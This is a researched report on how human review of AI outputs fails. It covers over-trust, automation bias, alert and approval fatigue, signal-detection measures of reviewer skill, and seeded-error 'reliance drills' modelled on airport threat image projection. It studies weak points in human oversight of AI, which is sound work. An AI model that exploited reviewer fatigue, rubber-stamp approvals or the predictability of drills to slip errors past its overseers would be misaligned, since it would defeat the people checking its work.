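# Over-trust and alert fatigue in human review of AI outputs

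## What human review is for and the two ways it fails

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks an AI system's recommendation, warning or proposed action, either before it takes effect or soon afterwards. For example, a radiologist confirms a finding that software has marked on a scan, a bank employee decides whether a flagged payment is fraud, or a programmer approves or refuses a command that a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software by itself) is about to execute. Review tends to fail in one of two ways. Reviewers accept wrong outputs without verifying them, which people usually attribute to over-trust, or they receive so many warnings and requests that they stop paying attention to them, which hospital staff call alert fatigue.

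Human review is meant to change the outcome when an AI output is wrong. A reviewer who would approve a faulty output as readily as a sound one delays the work without catching errors. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) argues that much human oversight of AI agents asks a person only to approve or reject, which someone who understands nothing about the output can do. He accepts that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the reasons are on record and the approver has read them. But nobody can tell from the approval alone whether a review took place.

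### A clinician's day

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an emergency doctor works at a hospital that uses AI in three ways. One program reads scans and proposes diagnoses, the prescribing system raises warnings, and an assistant drafts orders and letters for her to approve.

A human reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong AI output or by missing a problem the AI didn't flag. For example, a doctor might confirm nineteen correct AI diagnoses in a morning, then confirm a twentieth, pneumonia, because it fits the cough and the shadow on the X-ray. She doesn't open a blood result, already on file, that points to a clot in the lung. An hour later, she might look at an unflagged head scan for a few seconds and miss a small bleed that she would probably have found without the software. Interviewees for *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical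 reasoning*, guidance from Health Education England, the health service's training body in England, warned that clinicians under pressure may come to read a missing flag as a sign of low risk, even where the rule is that a human reads every image.

By mid-afternoon, a clinician has dismissed some sixty prescribing warnings. Most concerned drug combinations she prescribes every week, and several repeated a warning she had already answered for the same patient. Others appeared when she opened a chart to do something else. Staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported quickly dismissing alerts timed like that. The next warning is about a dangerous interaction with a blood thinner. It looks like the others, and she dismisses it too. Sixty is a modest number. According to *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on PSNet, a US government-funded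 patient-safety site, primary care clinicians in one study of the Veterans Affairs health system received more than 100 alerts a day.

A clinician has thirty AI-drafted orders waiting for review at the end of her shift. She approves them all, including one that orders a drug for the wrong patient.

That makes four errors. In three of them she went along with the system, and in one she brushed it aside.

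### From monitoring to calibrated trust

The problem predates AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators who monitored automatic controllers in chemical plants and other process industries. She observed that designers who thought operators unreliable automated what they could and left those same operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Much of what remained was monitoring, which people do badly. Citing experiments on vigilance, she noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She also saw limits in the usual remedies. Operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but someone must notice when the alarm system itself fails, and "a proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse rather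 than help".

Bainbridge's sharpest point is that if a plant installs a computer because it decides better than people do, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only check whether they look acceptable, and it is unclear by what standard. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. The doctor's task is more feasible, since she can open a blood result that the software never saw. The half-hour limit does not apply directly to her either, because it concerns long stretches in which almost nothing happens, and her day is crowded. But her job is broadly similar in that she has to find a rare error among long runs of correct outputs.

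In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways people use automation badly. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, so that monitoring lapses or decisions become biased. *Disuse* is neglecting it, and they held that false alarms commonly cause it. Designers often cause these false alarms by trading them off against missed cases without considering the base rate, which is how common the harmful condition is among all cases. Parasuraman and Riley also described *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it affects human performance. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so part of the blame for them can lie with designers and managers.

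*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Trust is based on beliefs about the system and influences the intention to use it. Reliance is the behavior that may or may not follow. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, distrust is trust that falls short of it, and calibrated trust matches it. Two further concepts from the paper matter a good deal for AI. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and *specificity* is whether it attaches to particular functions instead of the system as a whole. A doctor may be right that her software is very good on average but wrong to trust it on clots, if it reads clots badly. A reviewer's trust needs to match the system's actual reliability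 in each case.

In this report, over-trust is a belief, while over-reliance and under-reliance are behaviors. *Over-trust* is believing that an AI system is more reliable than it is in the case at hand. *Over-reliance* is acting on a wrong output when the reviewer could have caught the error. *Under-reliance* is rejecting or ignoring a correct output.

| | Reviewer acts on the output | Reviewer rejects or ignores it |
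|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Output is wrong | Over-reliance, if the reviewer could have caught the error | Error caught |

The lower left cell includes a condition because some errors leave no trace that a reviewer could find. In those cases, the fault lies with the system or with whoever thought review would be enough. The table also applies when the system raises no flag. If a program that flags dangerous scans leaves one unflagged, it implies that the scan shows nothing urgent, and a reviewer can wrongly rely on that just as they can wrongly rely on a diagnosis.

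People's trust in automation can differ from their reliance on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Skitka found the opposite in an experiment described in *Automation*, a report to NASA, where students underrated an aid but relied on it too much. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, and half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka's team told these students that the aid could err and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid was right 94% of the time, but the students estimated about 81%. On average, they still followed 3.92 of its 6 wrong directives, even though their gauges contradicted them, and missed 2.44 of the 6 events it failed to announce. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six events.

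The students gave their estimates at the end of the session, when they might have noticed some of the aid's errors, so the low figure may overstate how much they doubted it during the session. But they had heard before they started that the aid was fallible, and this did not protect them. Reminding doctors that AI makes mistakes may therefore correct their beliefs without changing their behavior. Removing the aid isn't an obvious solution either, because students who had it responded correctly to more of the 100 events, an average of 88.67 compared with 83.68 for those without it.

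*Automation bias* is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for evidence. Skitka divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not report it. The doctor's error about pneumonia was one of commission, and missing the unflagged bleed was one of omission. There is less agreement about the cause of automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, name a cognitive-heuristic account, in which the output serves as a mental shortcut, and an overtrust account. Alberdi et al. (2009) caution that "complacency" often seems the natural explanation when more complex decision-making mechanisms may be involved. It is safer to use "over-reliance"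 to describe what the reviewer did, without assuming why until the cause has been investigated.

### Fatigue and the cheapest response

*Alert fatigue* is a decline in attention to warnings after many false or unimportant ones. According to PSNet, most alerts that clinicians receive are inconsequential, so clinicians are usually right to ignore them, but they then ignore critical alerts as well. In one case, a hospitalized teenager received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic, largely because colleagues had advised the prescribing physician to "just ignore the alerts". The term is widely used but rarely defined. Ray Wilson et al. (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to physicians and found an operational definition of alert fatigue in only one.

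*Approval fatigue* is the same decline in attention, but to requests for permission, after a person has seen many harmless ones. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the AI company Anthropic's account of its coding agent, says that people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Alert fatigue may come more from a stream of uninformative alerts than from tiredness after long working days. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined about 1.6 million alerts to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept alerts. Acceptance was lower when clinicians got more reminders per visit and when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood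 of acceptance. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the months, although it should have if clinicians simply grew used to them. The study is observational, and it measures acceptance rather than correct decisions, so it doesn't separate missing a useful reminder from rightly ignoring a useless one.

Reviewers who have stopped paying attention still have to clear the queue, and they tend to give whichever response takes the least effort. Dismissing a prescribing warning is easier than changing the prescription and perhaps phoning the pharmacy. Approving a request is easier than refusing it, because a refusal stops the work and someone then has to explain what should happen instead. The same inattention can therefore look like distrust of computers in a log of warnings and like blind trust in a log of approvals. Hospital clinicians override most prescribing warnings,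 while Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts.

This is an inference, and high rates alone do not prove it, because most of the warnings may deserve to be dismissed and most of the requests approved. A hospital could test it by making warnings harder to dismiss than to heed. If the inference is right, compliance should rise even if clinicians' beliefs about the system stay the same. Anthropic's figures also offer slight support, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Plans may need correcting more often than single commands do, but general trust in the agent would be unlikely to produce such different rejection rates for the two.

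A manager who misreads the logs will pick the wrong remedy, one that doesn't shorten the queue. If she takes the dismissals for distrust, she might try to persuade staff that the warnings are good. If she takes the approvals for over-trust, she might circulate examples of the assistant's mistakes.

### Why one cure can feed the other failure

Suppose the hospital learns of the missed clot and attaches a caution to every AI diagnosis to check the blood results first. Nearly all the diagnoses are right, so the doctor rarely needs the caution. If the pattern Ancker and colleagues found holds here, she will soon click past the cautions, and she may also attend less to drug warnings because she now sees more alerts overall.

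Warnings do not always restore attention. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had ignored multiple alerts to keep his hands on the wheel (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). He may have been used to the alerts or believed the car could manage, but we cannot tell which from the crash.

If the hospital instead cuts its warnings to the few that matter, doctors read them again. But once doctors have learned to expect a warning when something is wrong, they have less reason to check for themselves when none appears. In Skitka's study, students with an aid that usually announced events missed those it failed to announce at more than ten times the rate of students without the aid. Bainbridge had already argued that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

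The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases in which the system raises a warning, and the *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases in which it raises none. Changing a given system's warning threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. Better information can lower both. For example, PSNet describes a warning about drugs that harm the kidneys, which could use the patient's kidney test results and appear only for patients at high risk. Some misses would still remain, so the reviewer has to keep checking cases where the system raises no warning.

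Calibrated trust depends on both the person and the system's design. Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to three sources: the user, the technical design, and the organization that sets the rules and the training. Health Education England wants clinicians to learn to recognize their own biases, and also wants workflows that make those biases less likely to matter. Bainbridge's half-hour limit is a reason to focus on design, since motivation doesn't extend it. Ancker and colleagues found evidence that both matter. In the same clinics, with the same software, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, so the reviewer does make a difference, but even the nurse practitioners accepted only 0.9% of drug alerts.

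## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

To test whether a review works, evaluators have to establish which AI outputs were right and compare that with what the reviewer did. Each output then belongs in one of the four cells of the earlier table on reliance. The reviewer's two error rates are the share of wrong outputs accepted and the share of right outputs rejected. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops.

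Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewer A accepts everything, so 100 errors get through. Reviewer B looks more closely, with these results:

| | Output is wrong (100) | Output is right (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer B accepts | 40 errors get through | 810 sound outputs go ahead |
| Reviewer B rejects | 60 errors stopped | 90 sound outputs spoiled |

B accepts 40% of the wrong outputs and rejects 10% of the right ones. Rejecting a right output also counts as a fault, because it delays the output or replaces it with something worse. B therefore leaves 130 faulty results, 30 more than A.

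### What an approval rate leaves out

Many organizations already know their approval or override rate because the software logs every click, but this rate is a poor measure of how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs contain errors. A reviewer who rejects 150 outputs at random would stop only about 15 of the errors. Another reviewer with the same 15% rejection rate could, in principle, stop all of them or none. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a similar example for accuracy, in which people who follow an AI exactly as often as it is right can reach 100% accuracy or fall to 33.3%, depending on which recommendations they override.

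A reviewer who approves an AI output may not have relied on it. A doctor who confirms an AI diagnosis of pneumonia, for example, may have reached the same diagnosis before looking at the screen. For this reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) infers reliance only where the person's first judgment differs from the AI's advice. A person has over-relied if they switch from a right judgment to follow wrong advice, and under-relied if they keep a wrong judgment despite right advice. Counting these cases requires recording the person's judgment before showing them the AI's.

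*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes two measures that use this record. *Switch fraction* is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. *Weight of advice* is how far they move toward the AI's answer, as a fraction of the gap between the two. For example, someone who first estimates 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 points, a weight of 0.75. Neither measure shows whether the person was wise to move. Both also suit language models poorly, because a reviewer of a long draft might keep one paragraph, rewrite another and miss a false figure in a third. For long drafts, the paper suggests measuring how much of the text people keep, tracking whether they open the sources, and planting errors.

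A hospital can count the wrong diagnoses that get through without recording what doctors thought before they saw the AI advice. That first judgment becomes useful when the hospital wants to reduce the number, because it helps identify doctors who would have made the same mistake alone. These doctors probably need better information about the patient, and the AI advice may not be the problem.

### Putting a price on each mistake

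B leaves more faulty results than A, but the faults may not be equally serious. If a spoiled output does one unit of harm, a missed error does 20, and stopping a wrong output does none, then A leads to 2,000 units of harm. B leads to 890, with 800 from the 40 missed errors and 90 from the spoiled outputs.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |
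| B checks | 40 | 90 | 890 |
| C rejects 150 at random | 85 | 135 | 1,835 |
| D rejects everything | 0 | 900 | 900 |

The last row shows that rejecting everything costs only 10 units more than B's checking, so at these prices the AI system and its reviewer together are barely worth having. The organization would do better to find this out before buying the system.

The ranking also depends on how the harm from a missed error compares with the harm from a spoiled output. B ranks above A only if a missed error does more than 1.5 times as much harm. Below that ratio, approving everything does less harm. An organization therefore has to decide how to weigh the two mistakes before it can call any reviewer well calibrated, and it should decide before it sees the results, while nobody knows which reviewers will benefit.

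### Skill and readiness to reject

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at telling right from wrong, or simply by rejecting more. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply it to people who check AI drafts, using two formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

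H is the catch rate, and F is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The sensitivity d′ ("d-prime") measures how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones, with 0 meaning no better than chance. The criterion c measures reluctance to reject, and is positive when the reviewer leans toward accepting and negative when the reviewer leans toward rejecting.

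For B, H is 0.60 and F is 0.10. The corresponding z values are 0.25 and −1.28, so d′ is 1.53 and c is 0.51. B has some skill and leans toward accepting. C, who rejects at random, has the same override rate but a d′ of 0.

Peh and colleagues also give the threshold with the best expected result. If correct decisions earn no extra reward, it is the ratio of right to wrong outputs multiplied by the cost of a spoiled output relative to a missed error. Here that is 9 × 1/20, or 0.45, so B should reject any output whose features are at least 0.45 times as likely in a wrong output as in a right one. Under the theory's usual assumptions, the matching criterion is ln(0.45)/d′, or about −0.52. B would then stop about 90 errors and spoil about 362 right outputs. The cost would fall from 890 to about 560, although B would be no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

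If a missed error is only twice as bad as a spoiled output, the best criterion rises to about 0.98. B should then stop only about 42 errors and spoil about 36 correct outputs. B's behavior, which is too trusting when the ratio is 20 to 1, is therefore too suspicious at 2 to 1.

Colleagues might well see a reviewer who rejects about 450 outputs to stop 90 errors as hostile to the system. If managers can't accept that rejection rate either, they probably think wrongly rejecting a good output is more than a twentieth as bad as missing an error, and they should raise the figure above one twentieth.

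These measures can mislead when counts are small. A catch rate of 0% or 100% makes z infinite, so Peh and colleagues add half a case to each count and one to each total. For A, who accepted everything, this correction gives a d′ of about 0.7, even though A did not distinguish between outputs. The formulas also assume that the signs of error follow two bell curves of equal width, and a single pair of rates is not enough to confirm this.

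A test that counts only caught errors would give a perfect score to a candidate who flags every statement. Peh and colleagues therefore include true but surprising statements alongside the errors, which candidates must leave unflagged to pass.

### What counts as success

The standard for a reviewer working with an AI depends on what the organization would do otherwise. If it would let the AI run without review, the reviewer and the AI together have to do better than the AI alone. If people would do the work by hand, the organization can use the weaker standard that they do no worse with the AI than without it.

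On average, people working with AI meet the weaker standard of outperforming people alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and found an advantage of 0.53 standard deviations. However, in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. This comparison is stricter than beating the AI, since the team also has to beat the person when the person is stronger. The same researchers found a similar pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI.

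*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 result, human-AI combinations gained 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was stronger. If that pattern holds, better AI will make the demanding standard harder to meet, because more reviewers will be weaker than the system they review.

These averages do not show that review is useless. Vaccaro and colleagues combined speed, accuracy and creative quality, and many of the tasks involved creating something instead of checking it. Plain accuracy also treats both kinds of mistake as equal. B lowers accuracy from 90% to 87%, but when the mistakes are weighted 20 to 1, it cuts the weighted total of mistakes by more than half. The analysis also has weaknesses. Results varied widely between experiments, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, and AI agents did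 the searching and data extraction, with only small human audits. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzes the studies behind the 2024 result and attributes its pessimistic finding to experiments that paid too little attention to how people learn. A reviewer who works with one system for months and is told which errors got through may do better than these averages suggest.

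A human-AI team can also beat the AI without catching its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) collected answers to 1,886 questions from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the questions where the model was least confident, people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

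In the same study, people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so a perfect choice between their answers could have added at most 8.9 points to the model's accuracy. Choosing by confidence added 0.4 points, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. An organization can estimate its own maximum gain by having reviewers judge a sample of cases without the AI.

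*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) reports a much better result from a trivia tournament. Teams answered a question, saw answers from two AI partners, then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing the correct AI answer whenever either AI had one would have been right 77.6% of the time. The setting was favorable because the players were experts and the question writers deliberately targeted different weaknesses in people and AI.

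It is unclear from recent reviews whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more common. In the tournament, players who were initially wrong failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases, while players who were initially right switched to a wrong one in 1.7%. Gor and colleagues also say, citing earlier research, that under-reliance is generally more common, but they give no figures and add that context matters substantially. In medicine, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, reports that wrong AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in 9 of 10 studies. This points to consistent harm from over-reliance but doesn't show how often it happens.

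Whether under-reliance or over-reliance is more common can depend on whether we compare counts or rates. B rejected 10% of the right outputs (90) and accepted 40% of the wrong ones (40), so under-reliance happened more often even though the rate of over-reliance was four times as high. When a system is usually right, people have many more chances to under-rely than to over-rely. Averages can also hide large differences between situations. In the tournament, under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the two AIs agreed with the team's wrong first answer.

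### Seeding errors on purpose

In ordinary work, nobody knows for certain which outputs are wrong, so nobody knows which errors the reviewer missed. A second person can recheck a random sample, but if 1% of outputs are wrong, 500 rechecks will find only about five errors. Testers can also place known faults, called *seeded errors*, among real outputs to see whether reviewers catch them.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes tests of this kind and compares them to the fake phishing emails that companies send their own staff. The paper sets out the steps in useful detail but reports no trial.

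The tester starts by choosing the errors. Each should be a mistake that the reviewer would avoid when working alone, since otherwise the test measures knowledge instead of reliance. It should also matter and not be too obvious. If it is unclear in advance how serious the mistakes need to be, Hunter and colleagues suggest using a range from minor to glaring. The system's own past mistakes are a sensible source. Peh and colleagues use two types common in AI summaries: claims that the source does not support and omissions of relevant information.

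Getting a model to produce a deliberate error for reviewers to catch can be difficult. Hunter and colleagues got an older model, GPT-4o Mini, to argue for a wrong diagnosis by instructing it to mislead. But when Peh and colleagues told a current model to state a falsehood, it refused all five times, and its explanation sometimes revealed the test. They now use ordinary code to insert errors after the model has replied.

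The errors planted in a drill must also stay harmless. In Hunter and colleagues' example, doctors review AI-drafted emails to patients, and the software blocks all outgoing emails during a drill. Managers can schedule drills to avoid emergencies, and doctors can suspend them when a case is urgent. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would run drills only in a separate training environment and accept that they would be less realistic. After a drill, someone has to check that no faulty advice got through and tell the reviewers what happened. Reviewers who aren't told may overcorrect and reject good outputs.

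Staff can know that drills happen, as long as they cannot tell when. An output with a planted error should look like any other in format, length and timing. Reviewers may still find the errors without reading closely, by using AI. In simulations by Peh and colleagues, an AI model given both a draft and its source corrected every planted error in all 15 runs. If reviewers may use such a tool in their daily work, the test fairly measures the reviewer and the tool together, but it is a poor measure of the reviewer's own attention.

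A catch rate measured on only a few seeded errors is imprecise. If a reviewer catches 3 of 20, the measured rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 36%. Catching 15 of 100 narrows the interval to about 9% to 23%. A reviewer who misses none still needs to be tested on at least 29 seeded errors to show, with 95% confidence, a true catch rate above 90%, and on at least 59 to show one above 95%.

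This creates a problem for Hunter and colleagues' example, in which one email in a thousand contains a seeded error. A doctor who reviews 50 emails a day would need 400 working days to see 20 seeded errors. A department of 40 such doctors would see 20 in ten days, but the result would describe the department as a whole, not any one doctor. Seeding errors more often gives faster results but takes up more of the reviewers' time.

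### What airports learned from fake threats

Airports have long used seeded errors in baggage screening. *Threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it, so the fake cannot distract from a real threat.

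Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed about 1.2 million responses to fake threat images from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of chance. About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough to compare groups. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 159 fakes per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, when about 82% of screeners had seen fewer than 324. The number rose because scores rose, and differences between screeners are hard to measure when most of them catch nearly every fake. Buser and colleagues therefore advise replacing the easiest fakes when the average score nears 90%.

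The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had almost 50% higher odds of catching the item in a covert test. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than they caught of the fakes. Scores on seeded errors are therefore better for comparing reviewers, or tracking them over time, than for estimating how many real errors they catch.

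One objection is that screeners learn to spot the test instead of the threat. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes giveaways such as a fake item that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe and a bomb that floats at an angle above a flat laptop. Screeners at one airport considered about a third of the fakes unrealistic. Screeners may also memorize the images. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied reported replacing at least a tenth of them every year, so many could have stayed in use for a long time. Scores rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity. The link with covert tests suggests that recognition is not the whole explanation, though it may account for part of the gap between fake and real items.

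Seeding also changes the behavior it measures. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, and airports use fake threats partly to make threats appear more often. If a hospital's AI seldom errs, its reviewers' catch rate could rise during a seeding program and fall again when the program ends. A screener who gets immediate feedback that a suspicious item was not a test may also wrongly conclude that the bag is safe, so Buser and colleagues want covert tests to continue alongside the fake threats.

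Buser and colleagues also could not calculate a false-alarm rate or d′ from the airport data. The system recorded only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected, and many of those contained electronics that passengers should have removed or too much liquid. Some checked-baggage systems instead show complete, prepared images, which can include harmless bags. Testers of AI review could likewise prepare complete cases, some sound and some faulty. These would take longer to make, but testers could discard unrealistic ones in advance and measure both hit and false-alarm rates.

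## Why people accept wrong recommendations

A catch rate measures how many errors reviewers stop, but doesn't explain why they accept the rest. Often they had the evidence to catch the error. The doctor who confirmed pneumonia could have opened the blood result, and Skitka's students had accurate gauges. Reviewers can accept the same wrong output for several different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

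### Attention and anchoring

People have limited attention and focus it where they expect errors, so they see little reason to check a system that is usually right. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes an argument by Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to seek other diagnostic information. The article also cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received drugs they did not need.

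A wrong cue may also lead people to stop searching too soon. Some radiology software marks suspicious spots on a scan, and a reader who has examined a false mark may stop before reaching a real abnormality elsewhere. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses this as a possible reason such software can help less than expected.

Reviewers who see a recommendation first may anchor on it, which means they examine all the evidence but judge it by how well it fits the proposed answer. For example, a doctor who has seen an AI's diagnosis of pneumonia may open a blood result that conflicts with it and explain the result away. This differs from a failure of attention, in which the doctor never opens the result. A log of which records reviewers open can help a hospital tell which of the two happened.

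*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
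|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The early run of correct suggestions may have made them less careful, or the suggested category may have anchored their ratings. The study's design can't separate these explanations, but a comparison group that saw wrong suggestions from the start would show how much the early run contributed.

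### What checking costs

Reviewers may also skip a check because it seems to cost more than it returns. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a simple model of this choice. A draft contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, the reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find it and R minutes to repair it. An error that nobody finds costs c minutes later on. The longer the reviewer has looked without finding anything, the less another minute is worth, and eventually it costs more than it saves. The model gives an error rate q† below which checking does not pay at all, and a best checking time V* above it:

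q† = κ / (c − R)

V* = κ ln(q / q†)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600. Checking saves time whenever more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If 5% do, the reviewer should check each draft for about 9 minutes.

But someone else often loses those 600 minutes. If the reviewer expects to lose only 60 of them herself, checking saves her time only when the error rate is above 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. With an error rate of 5%, she doesn't check, and every error gets through. She knows exactly how reliable the system is, so she is over-relying on it without over-trusting it.

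Over-trust also wastes time. In the same example, a reviewer who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per draft, but dealing with the extra errors turns that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes, provided the true error rate is above 8.5%. A manager who measures only speed would rate this reviewer as more productive.

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked drafts against company filings. When its instructions gave an error rate one-tenth of the true one, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, up from none. This result is not direct evidence about people, but some human evidence does support a role for effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify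 independently.

### Fluent text

Readers often take clear, confident writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject, and with human writers it sometimes is. A language model can write a false sentence as clearly and confidently as a true one, so readers can't use the style of its writing to judge whether it is correct.

It is plausible that fluent writing makes errors easier to miss, but the evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They caught objective errors and omissions at roughly the same rate. Fluency could explain such low rates, but so could haste or over-trust. To isolate the effect of fluency,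 researchers would have to plant the same errors in polished and clumsy drafts.

The wording of a wrong answer often gives no warning either. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on questions that are easy for people and used one of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, to label the wrong answers. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. The study did not label correct answers this way, so we can't tell whether doubt is a useful sign of error.

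Doctors do not always copy the text they are given. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' referrals to specialists. Researchers who tried to tell from physicians' notes which physicians had received the chatbot's help did little better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying in ordinary practice, but it doesn't show what physicians do when the chatbot is wrong.

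### Errors that rarely appear

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. They have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In a simulated baggage task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes a similar result for people comparing faces to check identity. They missed 25% of mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Players of an airport-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare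 Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. The rarity of targets had no reliable effect on sensitivity, so people could still tell targets from other items about as well as before. But their criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations, meaning they wanted much more evidence before reporting a target. This shift was not reliably smaller for professional searchers than for novices. The true figure may be lower, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results came with enough data to include.

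Feedback after every case was associated with a larger shift toward reporting nothing. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that people were right to report nothing, so they learn to expect nothing. A hospital that tells reviewers after each AI output whether they judged it correctly could therefore make them less willing to reject the next one. Without feedback, however, people in some classification tasks start to count milder examples as targets once clear ones become rare. A reviewer who did this would begin to reject good outputs over trivial faults.

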